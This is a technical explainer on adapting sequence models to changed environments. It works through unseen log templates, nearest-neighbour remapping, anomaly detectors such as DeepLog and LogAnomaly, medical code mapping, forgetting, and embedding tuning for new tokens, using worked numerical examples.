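# Adapting a sequence model to a changed environment: unseen inputs, few-shot fine-tuning, forgetting and reliability

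## Sequence models and the ways their environment can change

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The best-known examples are language models, whose items are words or pieces of words, but the method works on any ordered record, such as the messages in a computer's log or the diagnoses and prescriptions in a patient's file. Engineers train the model on sequences from a source environment, where it learns which items tend to follow which, and then use it in a target environment that may differ. For example, a second hospital might use codes that the first never used, or a software update might change the wording and order of log messages. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use a distribution shift. Adapting the model means improving its predictions in the target environment, usually with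 little new data and preferably without worsening the predictions that were already good.

### How a model predicts the next item

The items are called tokens, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read or predict. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from the lecture slides *LLM LE2 VT2026 Basics* (Heintz, 2026), the next word after "and thanks for all the" is "fish" with probability 0.70, "memories" with 0.10, "support" with 0.05, and so on.

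A token is only a label, so the model begins by looking up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the token's input embedding. The body of the network combines the vectors into a single vector h, which stands for the context. Every token t in the vocabulary also has an output embedding w(t), and the product of the two vectors, z(t) = h · w(t), is the token's score as a candidate for the next position. (Some models use one table for both jobs.) A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

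p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

If five tokens have scores 4.25, 3.00, 2.08, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 70, 20, 8, 1 and 1. These add up to 100, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01. Probabilities always add up to 1, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it. A token without an output embedding has no score, so the model can never predict it.

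Training compares these probabilities with the token y that came next, using the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(y), which is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when the correct token had probability 1, 0.69 nats when it had probability 0.5, and 4.61 nats when it had probability 0.01. Training adjusts the embeddings and the body of the network to lower the loss over all positions in the training sequences, not just the last one, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) points out.

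### A small example: file operations

In a simple example, a computer's log contains only four events: open, read, write and close. The model uses only the previous event, so a single table holds everything it has learned. Real models use a much longer history, but the arithmetic is the same. The vocabulary has a fifth entry, "unknown", for any event not on the list.

| Current event | Next: open | Next: read | Next: write | Next: close | Next: unknown |
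|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| read | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| write | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| close | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| unknown | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On this computer, a program typically opens a file, reads it and closes it. No unknown event occurred in training. The last column has a floor of 0.01 because a probability of zero would make the loss infinite if an unknown event occurred. The bottom row is flat because the model has learned nothing about what follows an unknown event. In a real network, this row would be less even because it would depend on the values in the untrained "unknown" vector.

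Now the engineers move the model to a second computer, which keeps its files on a remote server. This computer's log has an extra event, fetch, between open and read. Its software also sometimes omits close and goes straight from reading one file to opening the next.

### Four kinds of change

Fetch is an unseen input, a new symbol with no entry of its own in the vocabulary. Such inputs are common in real logs. Engineers usually turn a log message into a token by removing the variable parts (numbers, addresses, file names) and keeping the constant text, known as the log template, so a reworded message can become a new token. In *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) froze the template list after the first 70% of a Blue Gene/L supercomputer's log, a standard test set. Of the 2,746 templates in the full log, 1,222 first appeared after the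 cut, even though the whole log came from one machine. For the models that count or order events, Xiao and colleagues replaced each new template with "unknown"; other systems replace it with the most similar known template.

When the close is missing, by contrast, an open directly follows a read. Both tokens are familiar, but the first computer almost never produced them in that order.

Frequencies can change too. If the second computer mostly makes backups, the probability of a write after an open might rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Every step in its log would have been ordinary on the first computer, and only the proportions differ. A changed frequency and a new order differ in degree, since an order that seems new was often just very rare before.

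Finally, a known symbol can change its meaning. Suppose that on the first computer a close guaranteed that the data had reached the disk, but on the second it guarantees only that the data has joined a queue. The two logs could be identical, but an operator could not draw the same conclusion from both. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives an example from the detection of abusive text. The word "queer" is a slur from some speakers, while others have reclaimed it, so the same sentence can deserve different labels. Michel classifies this as concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs stays the same but the right output for a given input changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right output for each input stays the same.

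For sequences, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction*, write the same split as a product:

P(S, Y | C) = P(S | C) · P(Y | S, C)

S is the history, Y is the next event, and C is the context, meaning the outside conditions at the time. If only P(S | C) changes, some histories become more common and others rarer, but a prediction that was right for a given history stays right. If P(Y | S, C) changes, the predictions go wrong. For example, a shop's customers who buy ice cream in summer may tend to buy beach T-shirts next. A model trained on summer sales will keep recommending those T-shirts to people who buy ice cream in winter. Both products are in the model's vocabulary, and nothing in the input looks unusual.

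The obvious safeguard is to count unknown tokens and raise a warning when there are many. It covers one row of the following table.

| Change | In the file example | Does a check for unknown tokens catch it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbol | fetch | Yes | The check itself |
| New order | read, then open | No | High loss at that step |
| Changed frequency | More writes after open | No | A shift in average loss or in event counts |
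| Changed meaning | close no longer means "saved" | No | Only outside information, such as whether the data survived a crash |

Monitoring the model's predictions cannot reveal the change in the bottom row, because if the token statistics stay the same, so does the model's loss. Many current language models don't provide even the signal in the top row, because they split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are all in the vocabulary, so no unknown token ever appears.

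### Learning and forgetting

Adaptation has a benefit and a cost, and both are differences in loss. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define them this way, with L for the average loss per token on held-out data:

learning = L(target, before training) − L(target, after training)

forgetting = L(source, after training) − L(source, before training)

With several sets of source data, forgetting is the average over the sets.

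Suppose the engineers train the file model briefly on the second computer's log, with fetch still labelled "unknown". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses one stretch of log from each computer, with three predictions in each. The "before" column comes from the transition table, and the "after" column shows plausible values once training has shifted some probability towards the new patterns.

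| Log | Step | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | open → read | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Source | read → close | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Source | close → open | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Target | open → fetch | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Target | fetch → read | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Target | read → open | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The average loss on the target log is (4.605 + 1.609 + 3.912) / 3 = 3.376 nats per token before training and (0.693 + 0.223 + 1.204) / 3 = 0.707 after training, so learning is 2.669 nats per token. On the source log, the loss rises from 0.438 to 0.900, so forgetting is 0.462.

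The forgetting occurs because softmax probabilities must sum to one, so raising some lowers others. About 70% of the probability that moved to fetch after an open, and to open after a read, came from open → read and read → close, which are still correct steps on the first computer. Some of this loss is unavoidable for a model that sees only the previous event, because one event is not enough to identify which computer the log belongs to. A model with a longer memory could use a fetch from a few lines earlier to tell the two computers apart, and would not have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other.

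Han and colleagues further trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 40 million tokens of new text. Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on the old material, was 0.043 nats when the new text was mathematics, 0.080 when it was computer code and 0.657 when it was Korean. They trace much of the damage to the output embeddings. A rise of 0.657 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the right token on the old material fell by almost half.

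### From prediction to alarm

Sequence models are often used to find faults in logs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of the field, defines anomaly detection as the search for "unexpected or undesired" system behaviour. A sequence model measures only how unexpected an event is, so the method works to the extent that undesired events are also unexpected.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that many later detectors follow. It trains a recurrent neural network only on logs from normal operation. The network uses the last few events to rank every template in the vocabulary by its probability of coming next, and the detector flags the next event if it is not among the top k. Accepting only the top-ranked template would be too strict, since both "waiting" and "connected" are normal after an attempt to connect to a host. On logs with 29 templates from HDFS, a file system spread over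 many machines, the top-ranked template was correct for 88.9% of normal events, and the top five included the correct template for 99.8%. Raising k reduces false alarms but lets more faults go undetected.

Eje, Sharma and colleagues (2026) still use the rule in *LogNEO*, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and k set at 40 to 50% of the vocabulary. They inspected 50 false alarms and 50 missed anomalies on HDFS by hand. Most of the false alarms were rare but valid operations, and about seven in ten of the missed anomalies were faults that showed up in a number inside the message, which the template leaves out. So the method makes both kinds of error even in an unchanged environment.

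With k = 2, the untrained file model raises false alarms on the second computer. Its top two candidates after an open are read and write, so the detector flags every fetch. After a read they are read and close, so it flags every open that comes where a close used to be. The detector can also miss a real fault. If a program on this computer reads a file without fetching it first and gets an outdated copy, the detector does not flag the read, because the model gives read the highest probability after an open, 0.70.

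The model cannot sort this out alone, because the same pair of tokens can be a fault on one computer and routine on the other. On the first computer, a read followed directly by an open, with no close between them, may well have meant that a program was failing to release its files. Du and colleagues describe a real HDFS error of this type, which shows up only as a missing event.

Further training removes the false alarms on the second computer but can create new ones on the first. With the "after" probabilities, close drops to third following a read (read 0.35, open 0.30, close 0.20), so a detector with k = 2 would start flagging ordinary closes. The forgetting figure of 0.462 nats does not show this, because loss depends on the probability of the right token, while an alarm depends on its rank.

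Du and colleagues also measured how a changing log affects their detector, using the Blue Gene/L log because many of its templates occur only during particular periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, the detector caught every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of the normal entries. Training on the first 10% lowered that rate only to 38.2%. When a user marked each false alarm as normal and the network trained on the correction, the rate fell to 1.7%. That result assumes that someone reviews every alarm and never gets one wrong, which is a demanding requirement for an operations team.

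How well a bare check for new templates works depends heavily on the log. In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2024) found that most anomalies in the standard test sets have little to do with the order of events and that simple methods can find them. The code published with the review, *anomaly detection log datasets*, runs such a check on Blue Gene/L and catches 348,532 of 348,698 anomalous lines while flagging only about 0.1% of normal ones. It also trains on 1% of the normal lines, but it draws them at random from the whole period, so its training data include most of the templates that would be new to a detector trained on the earliest lines. The methods also differ, but the sampling probably explains much of the gap between 0.1% and 40.1%.

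On HDFS, the same check finds 6,065 of 16,838 anomalous sessions, or 36%. A check on pairs of neighbouring events, in effect a transition table like the one above, finds 13,535. A check that compares how often each event occurs in a session, ignoring order, finds 16,674. On the log of Thunderbird, another supercomputer, *FAME* (2026) reports that all 56,800 anomalies in the test portion had templates already on the list, so a check for new templates would have caught none of them.

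## Replacing an unseen input with its nearest known neighbour

The file model has no entry for the second computer's fetch event, so the engineers have to decide what it should read instead. Nearest-neighbour remapping passes the model the known token that most resembles fetch, which needs no further training. Engineers use this method because the options that take less work have weaknesses.

### Cheaper options and what they lose

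The simplest way to handle an unseen input is to drop it, so that open, fetch, read becomes open, read. *Try with Simpler* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a detector that does this, based on principal component analysis (PCA). The detector counts how often each known event occurs in a stretch of log, learns how those counts normally vary together, and flags a stretch whose counts do not fit. An unseen event has no column in the count, so the detector leaves it out. For the log of the Spirit supercomputer, the detector was trained on three samples of equal size, which left 404, 311 and 283 events unseen. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real (precision) with the share of anomalies caught (recall), was 0.738, 0.872 and 0.935 respectively. Three samples are not many, and a sample that covers more events probably also represents normal operation better in other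 ways, so the dropped events may not account for the whole difference.

The same researchers describe two similar stretches of the Blue Gene/L log. Both contain two routine status messages that did not occur in training, one about time spent in a signal handler and one about the number of interrupts. The first stretch ends with a fault, "Error receiving packet on tree network". PCA dropped the status messages, scored what was left at 17.391, which was below its alarm threshold, and missed the fault. The second stretch is healthy, but DeepLog raised an alarm because the next event was an unseen status message, which it could not predict. The miss was unusual for PCA, whose recall on the whole Blue Gene/L test set rounds to 1.000. Its main weakness there was its precision of 0.565.

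A shared "unknown" token records that something happened at that position, but not which input it was. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) describes translation systems in which a single symbol represents every word outside the vocabulary, so two rare words in one sentence look the same to the model. In hospital data the loss can be large. *MedRep* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vocabulary of MIMIC-IV, a large American hospital dataset, lacked 18.8% of the codes in patient histories from EHRSHOT, another American dataset, and 35.9% of those from Seoul National University Hospital. Many such codes mean nearly the same thing as codes already in the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues list five codes for nearly identical aspirin products, including a 100 mg tablet, a 100 mg capsule and a 100 mg tablet from a particular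 manufacturer. A model that had learned only one of them would treat the other four as unknown.

The engineers could also give fetch its own row in the embedding table, filled with random numbers. This keeps fetch distinct from other new symbols, but the network hasn't been trained on that vector, so its prediction after a fetch is arbitrary. The network also can't yet predict when fetch will occur. If the new output embedding is all zeros, fetch gets a score of 0 in every context, whether or not the program has just opened a file. In the softmax example from the first section, a score of 0 meant a probability of about 0.01. An untrained row is therefore useful mainly as a starting point for training.

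Language models split an unfamiliar word into known pieces, so that "prefetch" might become "pre" and "fetch", both of which have trained embeddings. This makes the sequence longer, and it helps only if the spelling carries the meaning. The code for one of those aspirin tablets is 1113143, and no split of the digits would identify it as aspirin. *LLM4Log* lists NeuralLog and LogRoBERTa among the log detectors that use this method, reading the message text instead of a template number. But the model has to be trained on text pieces from the start, so engineers cannot add the method to a finished model whose vocabulary is 29 templates. They can add remapping to that model in an afternoon.

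### The remapping algorithm

The model has no embedding for an unseen input, so finding its nearest known neighbour requires a second set of vectors that covers both known and unseen inputs. For logs and medical codes, these vectors usually come from the log template's text or the code's description. Ordinary word vectors are not enough because they exist only for a fixed list of words. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, points out this limit in earlier remapping work. *Augmenting Statistical Machine Translation with Subword Translation of Out-of-Vocabulary Words* (2018) avoids it by using fastText, which builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling and so has vectors even for words absent from its training text.

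The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the model goes into use, compute a vector v(t) for every known token t.
2. When an unseen input u arrives, compute v(u) in the same way.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between v(u) and every v(t).
4. Pick the known token t* with the highest similarity.
5. If that similarity is at least θ, a threshold chosen in advance, give the model t*. Otherwise give it "unknown".

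The cosine similarity is the product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(u, t) = v(u) · v(t) / (|v(u)| |v(t)|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions. With three invented ones, and v(fetch) = (3, 0, 1), the file example looks like this:

| Known token | Vector | Product with v(fetch) | Cosine similarity |
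|---|---|---|---|
| open | (1, 0, 3) | 6 | 6 / (√10 × √10) = 0.60 |
| read | (4, 1, 0) | 12 | 12 / (√10 × √17) = 0.92 |
| write | (1, 4, 0) | 3 | 3 / (√10 × √17) = 0.23 |
| close | (0, 1, 3) | 3 | 3 / (√10 × √10) = 0.30 |

With θ = 0.7, the model treats every fetch as a read. The three steps in the second computer's log now have probabilities of 0.70 (open → read), 0.40 (read → read) and 0.02 (read → open), instead of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.02. The average loss falls from 3.376 to 1.728 nats without any training. This drop somewhat overstates the improvement because the model no longer has to distinguish a fetch from a read, and mapping every event to a single token would reduce the loss to zero but make the model useless.

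With k = 2, the detector flagged every fetch before remapping. It now accepts them all, because read is among its top two candidates after an open. It still flags the open that follows a read, because remapping doesn't help with familiar tokens in a new order. It also still misses the program that reads a file without fetching it first, because the healthy sequence becomes open, read, read and the faulty one is open, read, and both were routine on the first computer.

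Clinical projects use the same procedure at a larger scale. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) applies it to roughly 4,700 Taiwanese insurance codes that had no direct counterpart in the model's shared coding system, turning each code's description into a vector and matching it to the most similar code in that system. The pipeline in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) uses nearest-neighbour search only as a last resort, with a threshold of 0.70 for diagnoses and 0.65 for other findings. It first looks for an exact match of the name, then (for diagnoses) for an official conversion between coding systems, then for a nearly identical spelling.

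### Substitution in machine translation

This idea was used in machine translation before it was applied to logs. *A Substitution-Translation-Restoration Framework for Handling Unknown Words in Statistical Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhai and Zong, 2013) describes a system that replaces an unknown word with a known one, translates the sentence, and then restores the original word's meaning. For example, if "Ghent" is outside the vocabulary and "Bruges" is in it, the system changes "the mayor of Ghent" to "the mayor of Bruges", translates that, and then puts the translation of "Ghent" where "Bruges" was.

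Li, Zhang and Zong later applied the method to neural networks in *Towards Zero Unknown Word in Neural Machine Translation*. They argue that a meaningless "unknown" token breaks the structure of a sentence, which makes the system worse at translating and ordering the known words around it. Substitution improved Chinese-to-English translation by more than 4 BLEU points over a standard neural system and by nearly 3 over a recent rival method for rare words. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100.

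Those gains don't carry over directly to log monitoring. Li and colleagues trained their translation model on text that already contained substitutes for rare words. More importantly, the third step of their method restores "Ghent" in the translation. "Bruges" only has to hold the place of a city in the sentence, and any error in its meaning disappears when it is replaced. A log detector has no such step, so the difference between the substitute and the original is lost before the model determines whether to raise an alarm.

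Subword splitting also removed much of the need for substitution in translation. *Improving Performance of NMT Using Semantic Concept of WordNet Synset* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) replaced rare words with broader concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. This gained 2.38 to 2.88 BLEU points over a system that worked with whole words, but only 0.39 to 0.97 over one that already split words into pieces. Substitution is still used mainly where splitting helps little, as with log templates and medical codes.

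### LogAnomaly's template approximation

*LogAnomaly* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2019) applies remapping to logs to handle new templates that appear between retrainings. A service might retrain its detector once a week, but a software update can produce new templates on any day, and each one causes false alarms until the next training run. DeepLog relies on corrections by hand, which Meng and colleagues consider infeasible when there are many new templates.

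Their detector resembles DeepLog but takes different inputs. It reads each of the last 20 templates as a vector computed from the template's words instead of as an arbitrary number. It also reads counts of each template, which can reveal, for example, that a program opened a file and never closed it. To build the template vectors, the engineers first collect pairs of synonyms and antonyms for the words in the templates. Some pairs come from WordNet, such as the antonyms "down" and "up". Others come from operators who know the system, such as the synonyms "interface" and "port" and the antonyms "powerDown" and "powerOn". An embedding method called dLCE then takes these pairs into account when learning a vector for each word. A template's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of its words.

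When a message fits no existing template, the system extracts a "temporary" template from it, computes that template's vector in the same way and replaces the vector with the most similar existing one. The list of template vectors therefore never grows between trainings, and the network runs unchanged. Meng and colleagues give no minimum similarity for a match and no fallback to "unknown", so their method is the algorithm above without its fifth step.

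They justify this by assuming that most new templates are "minor variants of existing templates". This is plausible when a developer has merely reworded a message, but it seems to fail often on Blue Gene/L. Xiao and colleagues report that 418 of the 1,222 templates that were new in their test period had no word in common with the templates already on the list. Some of these may be fragments that the template-extraction software failed to clean up, but a template that shares no words with any earlier one is not a minor variant. The other 804 each share at least one word with the old list, which is only weak evidence that they are minor variants.

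To test LogAnomaly on new templates, Meng and colleagues trained it on the first half of the Blue Gene/L log, which contained 257 templates. The second half had 503, and 299,174 of its messages matched none of the original 257. On this half, DeepLog had a precision of 0.382 and a recall of 0.977, and LogAnomaly had a precision of 0.804 and a recall of 0.932. For every 1,000 real anomalies, DeepLog missed 23 and raised about 1,580 false alarms. LogAnomaly missed more anomalies, 68, but raised only about 230 false alarms, roughly a seventh as many. Meng and colleagues report a 3.15-fold difference, but that figure compares the shares of alarms that were false (62% and 20%) rather than the numbers of false alarms.

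Remapping should produce this pattern of fewer false alarms and more misses. But the experiment cannot show that remapping caused it, because the two detectors also differ in their template vectors and their use of counts. LogAnomaly also accepts an event that is only similar to one of its top predictions. Isolating the effect of remapping would require running LogAnomaly with only remapping switched off. Meng and colleagues switched off the template sequence and the counts instead, in a different experiment that used 80% of the log for training.

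Two later groups compared the same detectors on Blue Gene/L, again training on the earlier part of the log and testing on the later part. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, found a small precision advantage for LogAnomaly, and Yang and colleagues found none.

| Comparison on Blue Gene/L | Training data | DeepLog's precision | LogAnomaly's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
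| Meng and colleagues | First 50% | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Le and Zhang | First 80% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Yang and colleagues | First 60% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

In Le and Zhang's test, LogAnomaly's recall was also much lower than DeepLog's (0.798 versus 0.988). They conclude that the way it matches unseen events is "not adequate" compared with models that learn from the meaning of messages throughout.

Neither re-test reproduced the original set-up exactly. Le and Zhang did not have the operators' word lists, so they used general-purpose fastText vectors, and Yang and colleagues rebuilt the detector from its published description. Both also scored whole stretches of log, up to an hour or 120 messages long, where a single wrong prediction can cause the whole stretch to be misclassified, while Meng and colleagues scored individual messages. Le and Zhang suspect that the original scores benefited from shuffling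 the log before splitting it, but Meng and colleagues report a split by time. It seems that the large gain of 2019 has not held up outside the original set-up, and that none of the three studies measured how much of any gain came from remapping.

### When the nearest neighbour means the opposite

LogAnomaly includes among its examples two messages from a network switch, "Interface *, changed state to up" and "Interface *, changed state to down", where the asterisk replaces the interface name. Standard methods learn a word's vector from the words around it. "Up" and "down" appear among the same words, so their vectors are close together, although one message reports a recovery and the other a failure.

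Remapping does no harm if the "up" and "down" templates are both on the list, because neither needs replacing. But if the training period contained no failure, the first "down" message is an unseen input. Remapping replaces it with its nearest neighbour, the "up" template, and the network receives a sequence in which an interface came up as usual. Because faults are rare, their messages are more likely than routine ones to be missing from the list, so remapping works worst on the faults the detector is meant to catch.

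Averaging the word vectors makes the problem worse. If each word's vector has length 1, all words count equally, and the vectors of unrelated words are at right angles, then two five-word templates that differ in one word have a similarity of (4 + s) / 5, where s is the similarity of the two words that differ.

| Known template: "interface changed state to up" | Similarity of the differing words | Similarity of the templates |
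|---|---|---|
| "port changed state to up" | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| "interface changed state to down", with ordinary vectors | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| The same, with "up" and "down" made unrelated | 0 | 0.80 |
| The same, with "up" and "down" made exact opposites | −1 | 0.60 |

Ordinary word vectors give a harmless rewording and a complete reversal of meaning the same similarity score. Meng and colleagues use antonym lists to give them different scores. But even if the lists make the vectors for "up" and "down" exact opposites, the four shared words keep the similarity between the templates at 0.60. If no other template is closer, a system that always picks the nearest one will still replace "down" with "up".

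The lists are also incomplete, because WordNet covers general English and operators have to supply the rest by hand for each system. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that counter-fitting, a related technique that adjusts finished vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart, needs ready-made word lists too. Many opposites in logs are also not antonyms in any dictionary. *ContraLog* (2026) presents a detector that learns vectors for whole HDFS messages, and it places messages about successfully served blocks in the same region as messages about exceptions while serving them. Someone compiling a list of antonyms would find no obvious pair of words in those messages.

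Newer text encoders have not solved this. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), antonyms can still score as high as synonyms in the embeddings of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a sentence encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the rewording also accepts the negation.

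Replacing an unseen input with a broader concept instead of its nearest neighbour loses detail, but it cannot turn a statement into its opposite. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) describes a conversion between two standards for hospital data. When the target standard had no code for an item, the developers used the closest broader concept that was still correct. If there was none, they used concept 0, which means "unknown". For example, a score for the severity of multiple sclerosis became a general severity score with multiple sclerosis attached as a qualifier. The method needs a curated hierarchy of concepts, which is available in medicine but not for most logs.

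### Choosing the threshold, and novelty as a warning

Setting θ too high makes harmless rewordings count as unknown, which brings back the false alarms, while setting it too low lets unrelated or opposite messages pass as familiar. A value that works with one encoder may be wrong for another, because encoders distribute similarity scores differently. The 0.70 in *Synthetic Hospital* is no guide to setting θ for a log.

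Engineers can estimate how θ affects false alarms by removing some known templates from the list, remapping them as if they were new, and counting the extra alarms at different values of θ. This test does not measure missed faults, because the templates they can remove come almost entirely from normal operation. Measuring missed faults requires labelled examples of faults with new templates, which few teams have before the faults occur.

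Where people have already mapped codes by hand, engineers can check the automatic mapping directly against theirs. *Representation learning to advance multi-institutional studies with electronic health record data* (2025) sets up such a test with 11,808 curated mappings for local laboratory codes, counting how often the correct code is among the top k candidates. Only k = 1 matters for remapping, because the model receives a single substitute.

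*EHR2Trace* (2026) matches medications by ingredient, strength and dose form rather than by overall similarity. It found a match for 129 of 139 free-text terms that a reviewer had mapped, and 93.8% of those matches agreed with the reviewer, which comes to about 121 right, 8 wrong and 10 unmatched. The wrong matches are more worrying because they look like any other entry in the record, whereas unmatched drugs are visibly missing.

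Even a perfect match can hide an anomaly if the warning sign is that the template is new. On Blue Gene/L, checking only for new templates caught nearly every anomaly, as the first section described, and Xiao and colleagues found that 55.5% of the anomalous stretches in their test period contained at least one new template. Remapping replaces those templates with familiar ones. It would have done less harm on Thunderbird, where no anomaly in the test portion had a new template. An engineer cannot know in advance whether anomalies in a new environment will contain new templates.

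It would therefore be sensible to keep the original message alongside its substitute. The sequence model can continue predicting from the known token, while a separate counter records that the message was new and how far it was from its match. Remapping alone always loses the fact that the message was new, and the counter adds almost no overhead. *EHR2Trace* does something similar for codes that have no standard equivalent yet, preserving the source code and a link to the source record so that a later analysis can still use them.

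### Using the unseen input's own vector

Remapping computes a vector for the unseen input but keeps only the name of the nearest token. The alternative is to give the model the vector itself. In the file example, the model would receive the vector for fetch, (3, 0, 1), instead of the vector for read, (4, 1, 0).

The difference matters most for near-opposites. If the vectors for "up" and "down" have a similarity of 0.96, a model that takes vectors as input can still learn to respond to the small gap between them. Remapping removes that gap, so the model cannot use it. But a model that takes vectors must have been trained on vectors of this kind from the start, and it may not respond sensibly to a point where it had no training examples. Remapping works with any finished model, including one that identifies templates only by number, and always supplies an input from the training data.

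Yang and colleagues tested the alternative with SemPCA, a version of the PCA detector that represents a stretch of log as the sum of its events' vectors instead of as event counts. An unseen event adds its own vector to the sum. They describe this at one point as mapping unseen events to seen ones, but the method makes no substitution. On Blue Gene/L, precision rose from 0.565 to 0.897, and recall still rounded to 1.000. SemPCA also detected the network fault that PCA had missed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the vectors of the two unseen status messages. They may be right, but the healthy stretch contained the same two messages, and SemPCA changed the representation of every event, including the error message itself, so the example doesn't show which change made the difference.

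Xiao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the same log. Their template vector is again an average of word vectors, here with more weight on words that occur in few templates:

e(t) = Σ IDF(w) φ(w) / Σ IDF(w), with the sums running over the words w in template t.

φ(w) is the vector of the word and IDF(w) its weight. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, these vectors gave an average precision of 0.676, against 0.448 for event counts with every new template as "unknown". With logistic regression, a simpler linear method, the order was reversed, 0.205 against 0.277. The counts also won with XGBoost in the earliest of four test periods, 0.902 against 0.838. So an input's own vector can be worth a good deal more than "unknown", but only if the rest of the detector can make use of it.

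Both approaches fail when the text contains no usable information. In this experiment, the 418 templates without a familiar word all received a zero vector. A zero vector has no direction, so its cosine similarity with any known template is undefined, and remapping would have had to treat all 418 as "unknown". Spelling-based vectors such as fastText's would give some of these templates a usable vector. Another option is to compare inputs by what happens before and after them, which requires some observations from the new environment.

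Kim and colleagues combine the two approaches in *MedRep*. A language model writes a short description of each medical concept, a text encoder turns the description into a vector, and a further network adjusts the vectors using known relations between concepts. The vectors cover about 1.8 million concepts, far more than any one hospital uses. They replace the patient model's input embeddings and stay fixed, so a code that is new to the model already has a usable vector. Substitution happens only during training, when the system randomly picks some codes in each patient's history and swaps each for one of its nearest neighbours. This exposes the patient model to slightly wrong codes before it is used on real ones from another hospital.

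Kim and colleagues report that models with these vectors keep more of their accuracy at other hospitals. Their result supports the vectors and the practice together, not remapping at the moment of use. Xiao and colleagues likewise compare "unknown" with the input's own vector, without testing remapping. *EHR2Trace* measures whether a match is correct, not how a wrong match affects a prediction. A direct test would run one trained detector on one log with new templates, using dropping, "unknown" and remapping at several thresholds, and count false alarms and missed faults separately. None of the log studies described here, from LogAnomaly in 2019 to Xiao and colleagues in 2026, includes that comparison.

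## Learning embeddings for new inputs

Remapping makes the file model treat every fetch as a read. The engineers could instead add fetch to the vocabulary and use some of the second computer's log to learn embedding vectors for it. In embedding tuning, they would train only these new vectors and keep every other weight fixed.

Fetch needs both an input and an output embedding. A poor output embedding can do more damage because the model uses it to score fetch in every context, including those from the first computer, while the input embedding affects only sequences that contain a fetch.

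### A new token as a new row

*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) analyses embedding tuning by treating a language model as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are tokens, and the transition matrix is a table like the one in the first section. Its row p_v holds the probability of each token following v. A new token u adds a state and a row q_u, and leaves the old rows unchanged.

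In the simplest case, u behaves exactly like one known token, and the task is to find out which. Suppose the engineers observe ten fetches, eight followed by a read and two by a write. They can score each existing row by its average loss on those ten events:

| Row used for fetch | Probability of read | Probability of write | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.607 |
| read | 0.40 | 0.17 | 1.087 |
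| unknown | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| write | 0.07 | 0.30 | 2.368 |
| close | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.605 |

"Open" is the best match for "fetch". Matching by text similarity gave "read" instead, because fetching and reading are similar operations, but what follows a fetch is more like what follows an open.

Picking the row with the lowest loss is equivalent to picking the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the observed frequencies. The KL divergence is the average extra loss from predicting with distribution q when the events follow p:

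KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Pethkar and colleagues prove that this rule identifies the right match for every new token, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 8m / min(γ² / ln² c, 1) × ln(2mT / δ)

- N is the number of training sequences, each containing at least one new token.
- m is the number of new tokens, and T is the number of old ones.
- δ is the acceptable chance of an error.
- γ is the smallest KL divergence between any two old rows.
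- c is the smallest probability the model ever assigns, apart from exact zeros.

The requirement grows slightly faster than m but only logarithmically with T, so a large existing vocabulary adds little to it. It rises steeply as γ shrinks, because similar rows are hard to tell apart.

In the file model, m = 1, T = 5 and c = 0.01. The closest rows, open and read, give γ = 0.289. For δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 10,800 sequences. This guarantee is very loose, because if fetch behaves like open, a Chernoff bound calculated directly for this table shows that about 40 fetches are enough for the same 5% risk.

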